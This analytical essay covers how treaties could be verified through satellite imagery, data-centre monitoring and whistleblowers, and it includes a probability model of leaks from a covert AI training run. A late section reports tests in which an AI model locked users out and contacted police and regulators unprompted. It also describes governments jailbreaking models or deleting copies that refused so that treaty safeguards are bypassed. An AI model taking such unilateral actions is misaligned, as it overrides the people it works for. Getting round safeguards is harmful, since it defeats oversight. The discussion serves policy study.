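The group found little evidence that Twitter could supply specific intelligence. Researchers looking for posts about Indian missile tests also collected many about cricket, because some of their search words had two meanings. Phones are concentrated in cities, but a secret site may be in a desert. People also tend to post what seems unusual to them, so they may overlook a sign that only an expert would recognise. Private companies own most of the data and can cut off access at any time. A government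 that knows analysts are reading its citizens' posts can also plant false ones.

Privacy is a further objection. The group suggested watching for unusual gatherings of technical experts and changes in what they publish, much as Rotblat's watchdog groups would have done. Software could monitor thousands of people at once in this way, most of whom have nothing to do with weapons and never agreed to help verify a treaty. The group wanted governments to start writing rules for such data, but it did not expect agreed standards soon.

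Asking people to collect information is riskier for them than reading what they have already posted. The group warned that anything that looked like recruiting citizens as spies could endanger both the citizens and the recruiters. It thought outsiders could most easily appeal to the public in stable democracies, which are also where people who report violations need the least protection.

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, an Indian researcher, put the objection more strongly in *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, a debate with Ibrahim and Ibrahim in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about how the idea would work in developing countries. She thought it might be irresponsible to encourage people in some of these countries to take part, since officials could treat them as a danger to national security. Many people there also see arms control as a tool of Western domination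 and might not want to help. Her Egyptian co-author asked whether a campaign for citizen monitoring could lead some people to hide what they knew. A phone that photographs a guarded building may also record the time, the place and the owner's identity, a danger that Melman's letter-writers did not face.

### The missile silos near Yumen

Analysts abroad can avoid most of this danger. In 2021, Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, made a major discovery in open-source monitoring while searching commercial satellite pictures of China's western desert. Near the town of Yumen, he found what looked like construction sites for silos, the underground shafts that hold long-range missiles. Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 sites in *Chinese ICBM Silos*.

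The sharpest satellite pictures cover small areas, so an analyst needs to know roughly where to look. Eveleth used pictures from the company Planet, whose many small satellites photograph large areas often but in less detail. Planet reports that his colleague Jeffrey Lewis said high-resolution pictures alone would not have been enough to find the field, though the company had an obvious interest in publicising this. Lendon reports for CNN that the researchers compared pictures from the previous four months with others from the most recent week. Eveleth then used older pictures to date the start of construction to March 2020, according to Middlebury.

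According to Shephard Media's *What's the reason behind China's ICBM silo building spree?*, the builders had covered many of the sites with inflatable domes about 70 metres wide. The domes hid the details of the work but did little to hide the project as a whole, because they were large objects in an empty desert and the sites formed a regular grid over hundreds of square kilometres.

On 26 July the Federation of American Scientists announced a second silo field, near Hami, with about 110 silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. A US Air Force research institute disclosed a third field in August (Kristensen and Korda, 2021).

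The Chinese state-owned newspaper *Global Times* reported a suggestion that the holes were foundations for wind turbines, while the Pentagon appeared to agree with the analysts, according to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base analysts say*. The analysts could test the two explanations by continuing to watch the sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes hundreds of pictures that showed almost weekly progress and new buildings apparently meant to support missile operations. This evidence made the wind turbine explanation much less likely, although the Chinese government had neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were silos.

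The pictures could not show how many missiles China would put in the silos. According to the Press Herald, Lewis thought there was "a very good chance" that China planned a shell game, hiding a small number of warheads among many silos. The 230 silos at Yumen and Hami might hold 230 missiles or only a few dozen. Portnoy had faced the same problem with multiple warheads, and in both cases the crews would know the answer.

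The discovery is strong evidence that outsiders can find large construction projects in a closed country, but weaker evidence that they could catch a treaty violation. No treaty limited China's silos, so China had less reason to hide them than a government that had promised not to build any. Even so, the public did not learn of the Yumen field until about 15 months after work began.

### The Princeton workshop

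Lewis worried that his own discovery would increase pressure on the United States to modernise its nuclear arsenal faster. A workshop at Princeton University in 2023 examined this kind of effect. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, by the workshop's organisers, describes a cycle that begins when a government names a country as a threat. Analysts buy pictures of that country's sites and publish what they find. The media report it, and politicians call for an investigation, which raises new questions and starts the cycle again. Each finding may be accurate, but the public still gets a distorted view if nobody examines other countries as closely.

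A Chinese citizen who published the same pictures of Yumen would have taken a far greater risk than Eveleth did. Commercial satellites have therefore given outsiders a better view of closed countries without making it safer for people inside them to speak. The organisers add that countries with little power may see demands for transparency as one-sided, and that disclosing nuclear information might sometimes encourage an arms race.

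They suggested involving people who live near nuclear sites and building expertise outside the West, for instance through countries like Brazil that already share civilian satellite pictures. They also thought nuclear analysts could learn from human rights investigators, who have clearer standards for public evidence and international laws under which they can use it.

The organisers left open whether the analysts should become a regulated profession. Formal standards might attract public funding and more trust, but they might also exclude newcomers and prevent chance discoveries. The Yumen case supports both sides. Eveleth was an intern when he found the silos, and the claim became convincing after experienced analysts spent months checking it.

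### Measuring data centres from above

Analysts now use the same methods to watch the data centres that train AI models, but the United States is the most closely watched country, partly because many American local governments publish building and pollution permits online. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that the research group Epoch AI started in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By early December 2026 the database covered 99 sites, still mostly American, with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. For comparison, New York City's peak electricity demand is about 11 gigawatts.

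Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures AI data centres. The group usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a permit, then searches satellite pictures of the area. A large AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, but it usually has rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, the researchers also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

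Cooling equipment helps show how much power a site can use, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, estimate its capacity from the size and number of its fans, and multiply by the number of units. They then allow for heat from other equipment. At one Google building in Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit implies about 212 megawatts.

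That match is unusually close. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 percent of the time. It also adjusted its model to fit known cases, so success on those cases doesn't independently test the model. Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch's researchers once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, realised this was impossible for a building of its size, and found they had misidentified the equipment.

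Analysts estimate the number of chips in a data centre by dividing its total power by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need. They often have to infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases.

Pictures can also expose false or premature claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a company's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with pictures of the site. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. A picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The company may, however, have meant something different by "steel structures".

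The same study describes how outsiders caught the AI company xAI exceeding a numerical limit. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October 2025 showed 12. The method worked because the turbines stood outdoors and the critics could complain openly to an authority with power over the company.

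### What the pictures leave out

Images taken from above a data centre cannot show what its chips are computing. The table lists what analysts can and cannot learn from public evidence.

| Question | Public evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI data centre? | Cooling units, generators, substation | Some sites have no visible cooling fans |
| Is it running? | Fan movement, possibly heat | How many of the chips are in use |
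| How much power can it use? | Cooling capacity, permits | A factor of about 1.4 in most cases |
| How many chips does it hold? | Power and the owner's known purchases | The type of chip |
| Who uses it? | Company statements | Rental contracts are often secret |
| Which model is it training? | None from pictures | Requires records or people inside |

Two sites in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia show how much the method can reveal in a less open country. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* identifies one building at a Huawei site as operational, partly because coloured streaks on its cooling fans show that they were turning. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at the other site only as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Neither project was secret, so they do not show how well analysts would find a data centre that the Chinese government wanted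 to hide.

Knowing a site's computing capacity is not enough to prove a violation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each H100 equivalent sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days, or between 26 and 50 days if the estimate were off by a factor of 1.4. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate would show that the site could break the limit within two months. But the same chips could be used during that time to answer users' questions or train ten smaller, legal models, and the building might look the same from above in all three cases. Public monitoring would therefore suit a treaty that capped the power or size of a site better than one that capped the FLOP in a training run.

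The database is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. If the remaining compute uses power at the same rate, it needs about 18 gigawatts, with a range of 4 to 37 across that interval. Even 4 gigawatts could power more than 20 sites the size of Huawei's. Most of the missing sites are probably small or not yet researched, but a hidden one would not stand out among them. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres from pictures without some idea of where to look.

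A government could also use the published methods to deceive the analysts. It could hide the cooling equipment or spread the chips among ordinary buildings. It might declare a data centre, then secretly move some of the chips elsewhere while keeping the fans running. The declared site would look unchanged, and outsiders might stop searching because they thought they had found the chips.

A data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months from planning to operation, however, which gives analysts much more time than a training run of a few months would. If they noticed a new site as early in its construction as they noticed the Yumen silos, other governments could ask about it before the first run began. Inspectors would know whom to ask, though they would still need the site's records or staff to find out what it was for.

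## How AI treaty proposals would use whistleblowers and interviews

Some of the people who work at a data centre know which model it is training, and satellite pictures cannot show this. Several plans for verifying limits on AI therefore rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews. These plans face many of the problems that Melman, Bohn and Rotblat worked on, but their discussions of insiders do not mention that work.

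### What the plans would limit

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues drew up an early list of ten methods for detecting training runs above an agreed limit and data centres that break rules on size or location. One method is whistleblowing, and another, the inspection of AI developers, includes interviews with staff. Their precedent for whistleblowing is a programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. After three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, the bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the SEC awarded the whistleblowers $83 million.

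The SEC's informants report companies to their own government, which wants the information and can fund the reward from the penalty it collects. If a government itself ran a covert project, the inspectorate would have to fund the reward another way, and the informant could not rely on the local courts.

In November 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart finished *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The paper covers three goals: finding AI chips, showing that known chips are not training a large model, and checking the results of tests on finished models. Scher and Thiergart think insiders could help with all three. Insiders could also say whether a developer was keeping a loosely worded safety promise, which no device attached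 to a chip could measure.

Baker and colleagues consider rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months, such as requiring a model to pass certain tests before wide release. They describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They write that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, but that the effectiveness of the last three is unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

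*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues in an Oxford-led group, examines agreements ranging from sharing safety knowledge to limiting AI in weapons. The group relies mainly on monitoring hardware and is the most sceptical about insiders. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 has the strictest limits and the most detailed legal protection for whistleblowers.

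### Visits to a secure building

Baker and colleagues start with an employee whose government or employer wants to stop her from reporting. Standard tools for private communication protect a message while it crosses the internet, but they do not help if a camera films her screen or if someone has tampered with her computer so that it can copy, change or delete what she types.

One proposal is for whistleblowers to speak in person. The party checking compliance would secure a building, perhaps a small office near the employer's, and the treaty would require the employer to send relevant staff there at regular intervals. Staff with nothing to report would go too, so a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. All visits would last the same time, so the employer could not identify a whistleblower by the length of the visit.

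The visit could also help an employee who does not know that anything is wrong. Suppose her team used 20,000 chips in March and her employer declared 5,000. She would see the discrepancy only if someone showed her the declaration, which may contain trade secrets that the inspectors should not read. Baker and colleagues describe a simple way to do this:

1. The employer loads its declarations, such as training code or the division of chips among projects, onto a personal computer.
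2. The employee reads the parts about her own work. A representative of each side supervises her from a place where neither can see the screen or keyboard.
3. The inspectors take a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files. If it matches the hash of the official declaration, she has seen the same document, although the inspectors have not.
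4. In her private interview, she tells the inspectors whether the declaration is true.

These visits fix a weakness in the earlier channels. A government could have opened selected letters under Melman's scheme or watched the doors of Szilard's offices. The visits involve no letters, and a government watching the door would learn only that the employer had obeyed the treaty.

However, Szilard's informant would have arrived with his family and stayed under protection, whereas an AI engineer would go back to work the same day. Her employer might still identify her once the inspectors acted on her information.

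The scheme also becomes cumbersome for very large firms. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud business each have about 100,000 employees, and Baker and colleagues doubt that all of them could make such visits. As a rough estimate, if each employee made a half-hour visit every three months, there would be 400,000 visits a year. An inspector who spent 1,500 hours a year in these meetings could handle 3,000, so one company would need about 133 inspectors. If each visit took half a working day with travel, the company would lose nearly 1 percent of its staff time. But two inspectors could see all 1,254 people whom Google listed as contributors to its first Gemini models on the same schedule.

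A staff of 133 is small compared with the 15,000 or more inspectors in Melman's plan for the United States, but the same treaty would have to cover chip makers, cloud companies, builders and power suppliers in several countries. Baker and colleagues would therefore call in mainly the most relevant staff. Others could use ordinary anonymous channels to report, which may be safe enough for people whom nobody is watching closely.

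A shorter list lets a violator leave people off it or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and check whether a team is unusually small. The visitors could also report the deception themselves. These checks are useful for a well-known company but would do little to find a secret team whose members have never published and have no visible connection to the company.

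### A right to report in the draft treaty

Scher and three colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of what the most powerful models of 2024 needed, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 high-end chips unless they are monitored, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its Executive Council.

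Article X protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, including a planned one. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, as well as relatives and close associates who help or are in danger. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute, imprison or threaten them, and a confidentiality agreement cannot bind them to silence. Mistreating an informant is itself a violation, and the Council can call for sanctions in response. Member states must offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

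The draft creates a right to report but, unlike the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, no duty to do so. It also protects families, which the nuclear convention does not.

Another paragraph of Article X could undo much of this protection by requiring the treaty's technical body, which receives the reports, to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the body would apparently have to give her report to her own government as well as to the United States, whereas Portnoy's plan would have sent a citizen's letter only to the rival power. The article also requires the body to protect her identity, but it does not specify which rule takes priority, and the details of her report could identify her even without her name.

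The accused government could also block the investigation, because inspecting a suspected site requires consensus in the Executive Council. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other parties would still have little more than the original report as evidence.

### Interviews, attestations and sting operations

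Even if nobody blows the whistle, an interviewee may reveal a violation by mistake. Baker and colleagues want interviews partly because accomplices may struggle to lie consistently. The draft treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do research that is now banned, or who work in related fields. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and thinks tracking a significant fraction of the world's top technical researchers may be feasible.

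The draft allows a researcher's home state to oversee her interview to prevent misconduct. This is reasonable, since foreign officials might threaten her or try to recruit her. But if her own government is cheating, she has most reason to fear its representative. *Mechanisms* has a better arrangement, with interviews in neutral places and guarantees of confidentiality and safety.

In 2026 Scher catalogued 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research, using the draft treaty as a basis. Of the eight meant for covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers first, interviews fourth and lie detection seventh. Like Orlansky in 1962, he argues that even an unreliable lie detector could suggest where to investigate further. He also favors sponsoring research to improve the technology, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing it further because governments could abuse it.

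Several of Scher's other methods would pressure people to speak. Officials could run sting operations, pretending to recruit for a secret project. An engineer who received a real offer would then have to consider that it might be a test, so reporting it would be the safe choice. National leaders could declare that working on a covert project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it, which is close to what Pool wanted from Khrushchev. As a precedent, Scher cites CIA director James Schlesinger's 1973 order that all employees report activities outside the agency's legal charter.

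Scher would also have developers submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no banned research is under way or planned. This comes close to a duty to report, because an employee who knows of a violation and is asked to sign must lie in writing, refuse or speak up. A company could get around this by asking only employees who don't know of the violation, unless the inspectors choose who signs.

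| Question | Baker and colleagues | Draft treaty | Scher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is reporting a duty? | No, but selected staff must attend visits | No, it is a protected right | No, but some staff would sign statements |
| Who is protected? | Staff of developers and suppliers | Anyone with relevant information, relatives and associates | Whistleblowers, with asylum for families |
| Is there asylum? | Possibly | Yes, with travel documents | Possibly |
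| Is there a reward? | Possibly, after independent confirmation | Not in the treaty text | Yes, on the SEC's model if possible |
| Who attends interviews? | Employee and inspectors, with limits on the questions | The home state may oversee them | The home state may oversee them |
| How do inspectors check a report? | Against declarations and other layers | Council review, then an inspection by consensus | Further investigation, possibly with an international search warrant |

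### Feasible to set up, but doubtful against secret projects

*Mechanisms* gives whistleblower programmes and interviews its highest feasibility rating. It estimates that each could be ready in less than a year, while many of its technical methods would take several years. Scher and Thiergart argue that states have used both before and need no new technology. But a programme that is quick to set up may still produce no reports. The Security Council created a right to private interviews in Iraq with a single resolution, but most of the scientists whom inspectors asked did not give a private interview.

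Harack and colleagues assume that governments will use AI for secret military work, and they doubt that insiders could reveal it. A government can show inspectors everything that one team does, but it cannot easily prove that no other team exists. It can hide the forbidden work from everyone who meets the inspectors, staff the project with loyal people and privately threaten their families. Inspectors have no practical way to rule out such threats.

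Harack and colleagues considered two stronger forms of protection. In the first, an informant and her family could move permanently to a country allied with neither side, which would keep them safe but reveal who had spoken. In the second, each employee could answer a single yes-or-no question in a neutral building, and the inspectors and the government would see only the totals. This would hide the informant well, but inspectors who saw three yeses among 200 answers would not know where to look, or whether three people had misunderstood the question. They concluded that whistleblowing could help verify rules for relatively open work, such as academic research in an open society, but not for militaries or secret government projects.

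MIRI's draft treaty relies on whistleblowers in just these places, including military sites that foreign intelligence may not be able to reach. MIRI argues that people in a covert project may fear superintelligence and want someone to stop it. The disagreement is therefore about how many people with this fear would remain after a security service had chosen the staff, and the draft offers no evidence on this. Fear could also keep people working if they believed that the rival was building superintelligence too.

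The proposals are also not fully independent of each other. Scher worked on *Mechanisms*, the draft treaty, the 2026 catalogue and the Oxford report. Peter Barnett worked on the draft treaty and Wasil's list, and Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford report and with Baker. Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with the idea of regular interviews. The proposals' broad support for whistleblower programmes therefore partly reflects the judgement of a few people who know each other's work.

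### Secrets, spying and consent

Employees who report violations could also reveal how their company trains its models. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on what employees may disclose, and that employees be forbidden to hand over models, data or code. That would stop the theft of large files, but an engineer could still explain a valuable training method from memory in a few minutes.

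To keep inspectors within their limits, Baker and colleagues would let an employer ask its staff whether inspectors had pressed them for secrets. Honest companies need this safeguard, but a cheating company could use the same conversations to find out who had talked or to frighten staff before the next visit.

Regular private meetings could also become a cover for espionage. Officials of a rival power would meet many of the country's most important AI engineers several times a year and could look for those with debts or grievances to recruit as spies. Using inspectors from neutral countries would reduce this risk, but the draft treaty gives the interviews to American and Chinese officials, on the expectation that each country will insist on gathering its own evidence. Baker and colleagues think governments may regard a formal whistleblower programme as more legitimate than spying. That is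 plausible as long as officials use the interviews only for verification, but a single case of an engineer being recruited could end the interviews.

Neither the United States nor China has accepted anything like these provisions. The draft acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Its treaty text leaves out rewards, which it notes some might see as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Harack and colleagues expect no state to agree to thorough interviews about work central to its security.

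Asylum may be the hardest provision to accept, because China and the United States would have to promise each other to let some of their most valuable engineers leave. The draft cites a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists, but neither law required another government to let people go.

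### AI models that refuse or report

All these schemes need human witnesses, but a covert project may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest that a treaty could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could undo the training that makes the systems do this, but the people who undid it would then know of the violation.

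Models that refuse to break rules have received more attention. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose AI agents that obey the people they work for unless an instruction is illegal. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extend this to international law in *Treaty-Following AI*. Two states would agree on a treaty text, and each would deploy agents that refuse to break it. For instance, an agent would refuse to move chips out of a monitored data centre. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that states could then accept less intrusive monitoring. They leave open how reliably agents would interpret a treaty, and discuss how to make a state legally responsible for its agents' actions.

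Inspectors would also have to confirm that every important model had this training. *Mechanisms* suggests they could check by rerunning part of it. It rates an agreement that models must refuse to help violate treaties as only moderately feasible, with a timeline of "1–100? years". The range is wide because the difficulty depends on how capable the models are. Users can still get around a model's rules with carefully written requests, known as jailbreaks. Scher and Thiergart think that developers could fix this for current models within a few years, but that making a much more capable system reliably keep its values may be extremely difficult. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their report adds that nothing can yet stop a determined attacker who has a model's files from bypassing its rules. A government that cheats with its own model would have those files. MIRI would still include a rule against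 violating international agreements, since it might sometimes work.

Current agents often fail to refuse even when the rules come from their own developer. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests in which agents received tasks that would break European Union law. The developer's usage policy could also be read to forbid something in every task, yet the agents mostly did not refuse. The tests concerned business uses, and some of the policies were vague, so the results do not show how an agent would respond to a clear treaty ban. A government could also compartmentalize the work so that no single request looked forbidden. An agent that wrote one piece of ordinary code would then have as little information about the project as a worker who machined a valve for the V-2.

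Some AI models have tried to report wrongdoing without any treaty. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described tests of its model Claude Opus 4 in invented situations. When the model had access to tools such as email, saw evidence of serious wrongdoing and had been told to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of computer systems or wrote to the police and the press. In one test it emailed American regulators about a fictional company that was falsifying drug trial data. Anthropic had not built this as a feature, and warned that the model could make a serious mistake if a user gave it incomplete or misleading information.

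In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models to rule out unauthorised reporting to outsiders for now. The company thinks that their judgement is not yet good enough, that errors could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. If a company's models handled ten million tasks a day and wrongly reported only one in a million, they would send 3,650 false reports a year. By comparison, the European Commission of Human Rights took about 18 years to receive 4,600 applications. People could also plant false evidence to make a model accuse an innocent rival.

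A treaty could answer part of this objection by authorising models to report to one inspectorate, under agreed rules and with human investigators checking each report. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people that way. Inspectors could use software to search the records of every declared model for signs of forbidden research.

None of this would work for a model in an undeclared data centre with no outside connection, because the model could not send a report and inspectors would not know its records existed. The government could also test copies of the model thousands of times, find a wording of the request that none refused, and delete the copies that had objected. It could not do this with an engineer, who would remember being asked.

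## Could insiders expose a covert training run?

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and its inspectorate accepts reports from anyone. One government signs the treaty but holds back 10,000 high-end chips before the inspectorate can register them. It puts them in a converted government building under a cover story and spends two years training a forbidden model. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the project can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times the limit. The building would need roughly 15 megawatts, less than a tenth of the cooling capacity that Epoch AI estimated for one Google building in Nebraska. Analysts could easily overlook it in satellite pictures, so the inspectorate might have to rely on people inside the project.

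### Who would have to take part

The government would need people to divert and move the chips, convert the building and supply it with power. Technicians would keep the machines running while engineers and researchers prepared the data and trained the model. Security officers would watch the staff, and a few officials would pay for the project and deceive the inspectorate.

Most of the people who knew the purpose would be engineers and researchers. Google's first Gemini models had 1,254 contributors, but they worked on a whole family of commercial products. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed only about 200 people in its report on V3, a model it released in December 2024. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the limit in this example. The table assumes 350 engineers and researchers. Its other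 numbers are rougher guesses, since no government has published a staff list for a secret training run.

| Work | People who take part | People who know the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting and moving the chips | 100 | 10 |
| Converting the building and supplying power | 500 | 10 |
| Running the data centre | 100 | 30 |
| Engineering and research | 350 | 350 |
| Security | 150 | 50 |
| Officials and managers | 50 | 50 |
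| Total | 1,250 | 500 |

Most of the other 750 people would think they were working on an ordinary government data centre. Secrecy alone would not make them suspicious, because it is common in lawful projects. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 American states. In most cases, local officials had signed secrecy agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. An electrician who did not know who owned a data centre would have little reason to report it to an inspectorate.

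### The chance that at least one person reports

A simple formula gives the chance of at least one report:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

Here n is the number of people who know the purpose, t is the number of years the project lasts, and q is the yearly chance that each of them sends a report useful enough to lead inspectors to the project. If q is 0.1 percent and the project lasts two years, P is about 10 percent for 50 people, 63 percent for 500 and nearly 100 percent for 5,000.

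The Soviet biological weapons programme gives a rough check on q. If only staff with full clearance knew its purpose, there was one known disclosure for every 1,200 to 7,300 person-years those staff worked.

| Yearly chance per person | 50 people know | 500 people know | 5,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,200 (Soviet programme, high rate) | 8% | 57% | Nearly 100% |
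| 1 in 7,300 (Soviet programme, low rate) | 1% | 13% | 75% |

For the 500 insiders in this example, the chance of a report is therefore between 13 and 63 percent. The Soviet rates may be too low for a treaty with a safe reporting channel and too high for a stable dictatorship.

The result also depends heavily on who counts as informed. The whole Soviet workforce produced one disclosure for every 170,000 to 1 million person-years. Applying that rate to all 1,250 people in the training project gives only a 0.2 to 1.5 percent chance of disclosure.

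### Grimes's model of conspiracies

The physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar formula to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, treated leaks as random events, like cars arriving at a traffic light. He estimated how often people leak from three American scandals that insiders had exposed:

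- Edward Snowden revealed the PRISM surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA) after about six years.
- Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, 25 years after it had become clearly unethical.
- Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI about six years after he began warning his superiors.

For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out. He then used the number of staff and years to estimate the yearly chance that any one person would leak, which ranged from about 1 in 244,000 at the NSA to 1 in 4,100 at the FBI laboratory. Even using the lowest rate, which favors the conspirators, he found that a moon hoax involving NASA's 411,000 employees would have a 95 percent chance of failing within four years.

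A covert training run would involve few people by comparison. At the same low rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure. For the 1,250 people in this example, Grimes's formula gives a 1 percent chance of exposure in two years at his lowest rate and 41 percent at his highest. The lowest rate was a cautious assumption for his purpose, but here it would reassure a government that wants to cheat.

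Much of the gap between his rates comes from how he counted people. He included all 30,000 NSA employees, although he thought far fewer knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 had known, the rate would have been about 1 in 8,000, close to the low Soviet rate.

Grimes drew the model's rates only from secrets that came out. Secrets that are still hidden would lower the rates if they could be counted. Grimes acknowledged this problem but thought his cautious assumptions elsewhere outweighed it. His examples are also a poor match for a secret state project, because all three whistleblowers lived in a country with a free press and the Tuskegee doctors had been publishing their results in medical journals for decades.

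The mathematics also has faults. In the original paper, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the conspirators died, although deaths cannot undo a leak. Grimes fixed this in a *Correction* about five weeks later and said that his conclusions still held. But the corrected formula, which he used again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, caps the expected number of leaks at one a year. A secret known to a million people would therefore have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. The cap makes little difference when only a few hundred people know the secret, but the simpler formula above avoids it.

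The Manhattan Project is a useful check because it was much larger than any of Grimes's cases. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). A staff of that size would produce about one leak every two years at Grimes's lowest rate and about 32 a year at his highest. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union, but no insider exposed the project to the public before August 1945. An insider on a covert training run might likewise tell a foreign government instead of the inspectorate. That government might then keep the information from the public, as Britain and the United States did for years after Pasechnik defected.

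### When insiders keep silent together

These formulas all assume that people decide independently, but staff under one security service do not. Suppose that in half of all such projects the security service is so effective that nobody ever reports, and in the other half each person has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting each year. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one report falls from 63 to 43 percent for 500 people. For 5,000 people it falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent, and adding more people cannot raise it further.

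People can also prompt each other to speak. An engineer who sees a colleague resign in protest may realise that others share her doubts, and a failed purge may frighten many people into leaving at once. Grimes noted that his model ignored such interactions and suggested simulating individual conspirators with different motives. Simulating a covert training run this way would require data about the staff that only the government has.

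### After someone sends a report

A report must still reach the inspectorate, the inspectorate must take it seriously, and inspectors must confirm it before the government finishes the model. Suppose the chances of these steps are 80, 60 and 40 percent, each assuming the previous step succeeded. The report then has about a 19 percent chance of being confirmed in time.

The effect on the whole project depends on whether every report faces the same obstacle. If the accused government can veto an inspection, as the United States and China could under MIRI's draft treaty, a tenth report may fail for the same reason as the first. If a report fails only because a letter was lost or an inspector was sceptical, the next might succeed. The table uses a yearly chance of 0.1 percent per person.

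| People who know | At least one report | Exposure in time if all reports meet the same obstacles | Exposure in time if each report has its own chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 500 | 63% | 12% | 17% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 19% | 85% |

An insider who describes only what an AI can do may struggle to persuade anyone. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about secret progress inside AI companies, predicts that the public might dismiss such a warning as hype. One reader replied that a company could stage false leaks to make a real one less believable. Another replied that a whistleblower would need evidence such as internal logs or correspondence. Someone reporting to an inspectorate has an easier task because she can give it, for example, the address of a building with 10,000 unregistered chips. Inspectors can check that without judging how capable the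 model is.

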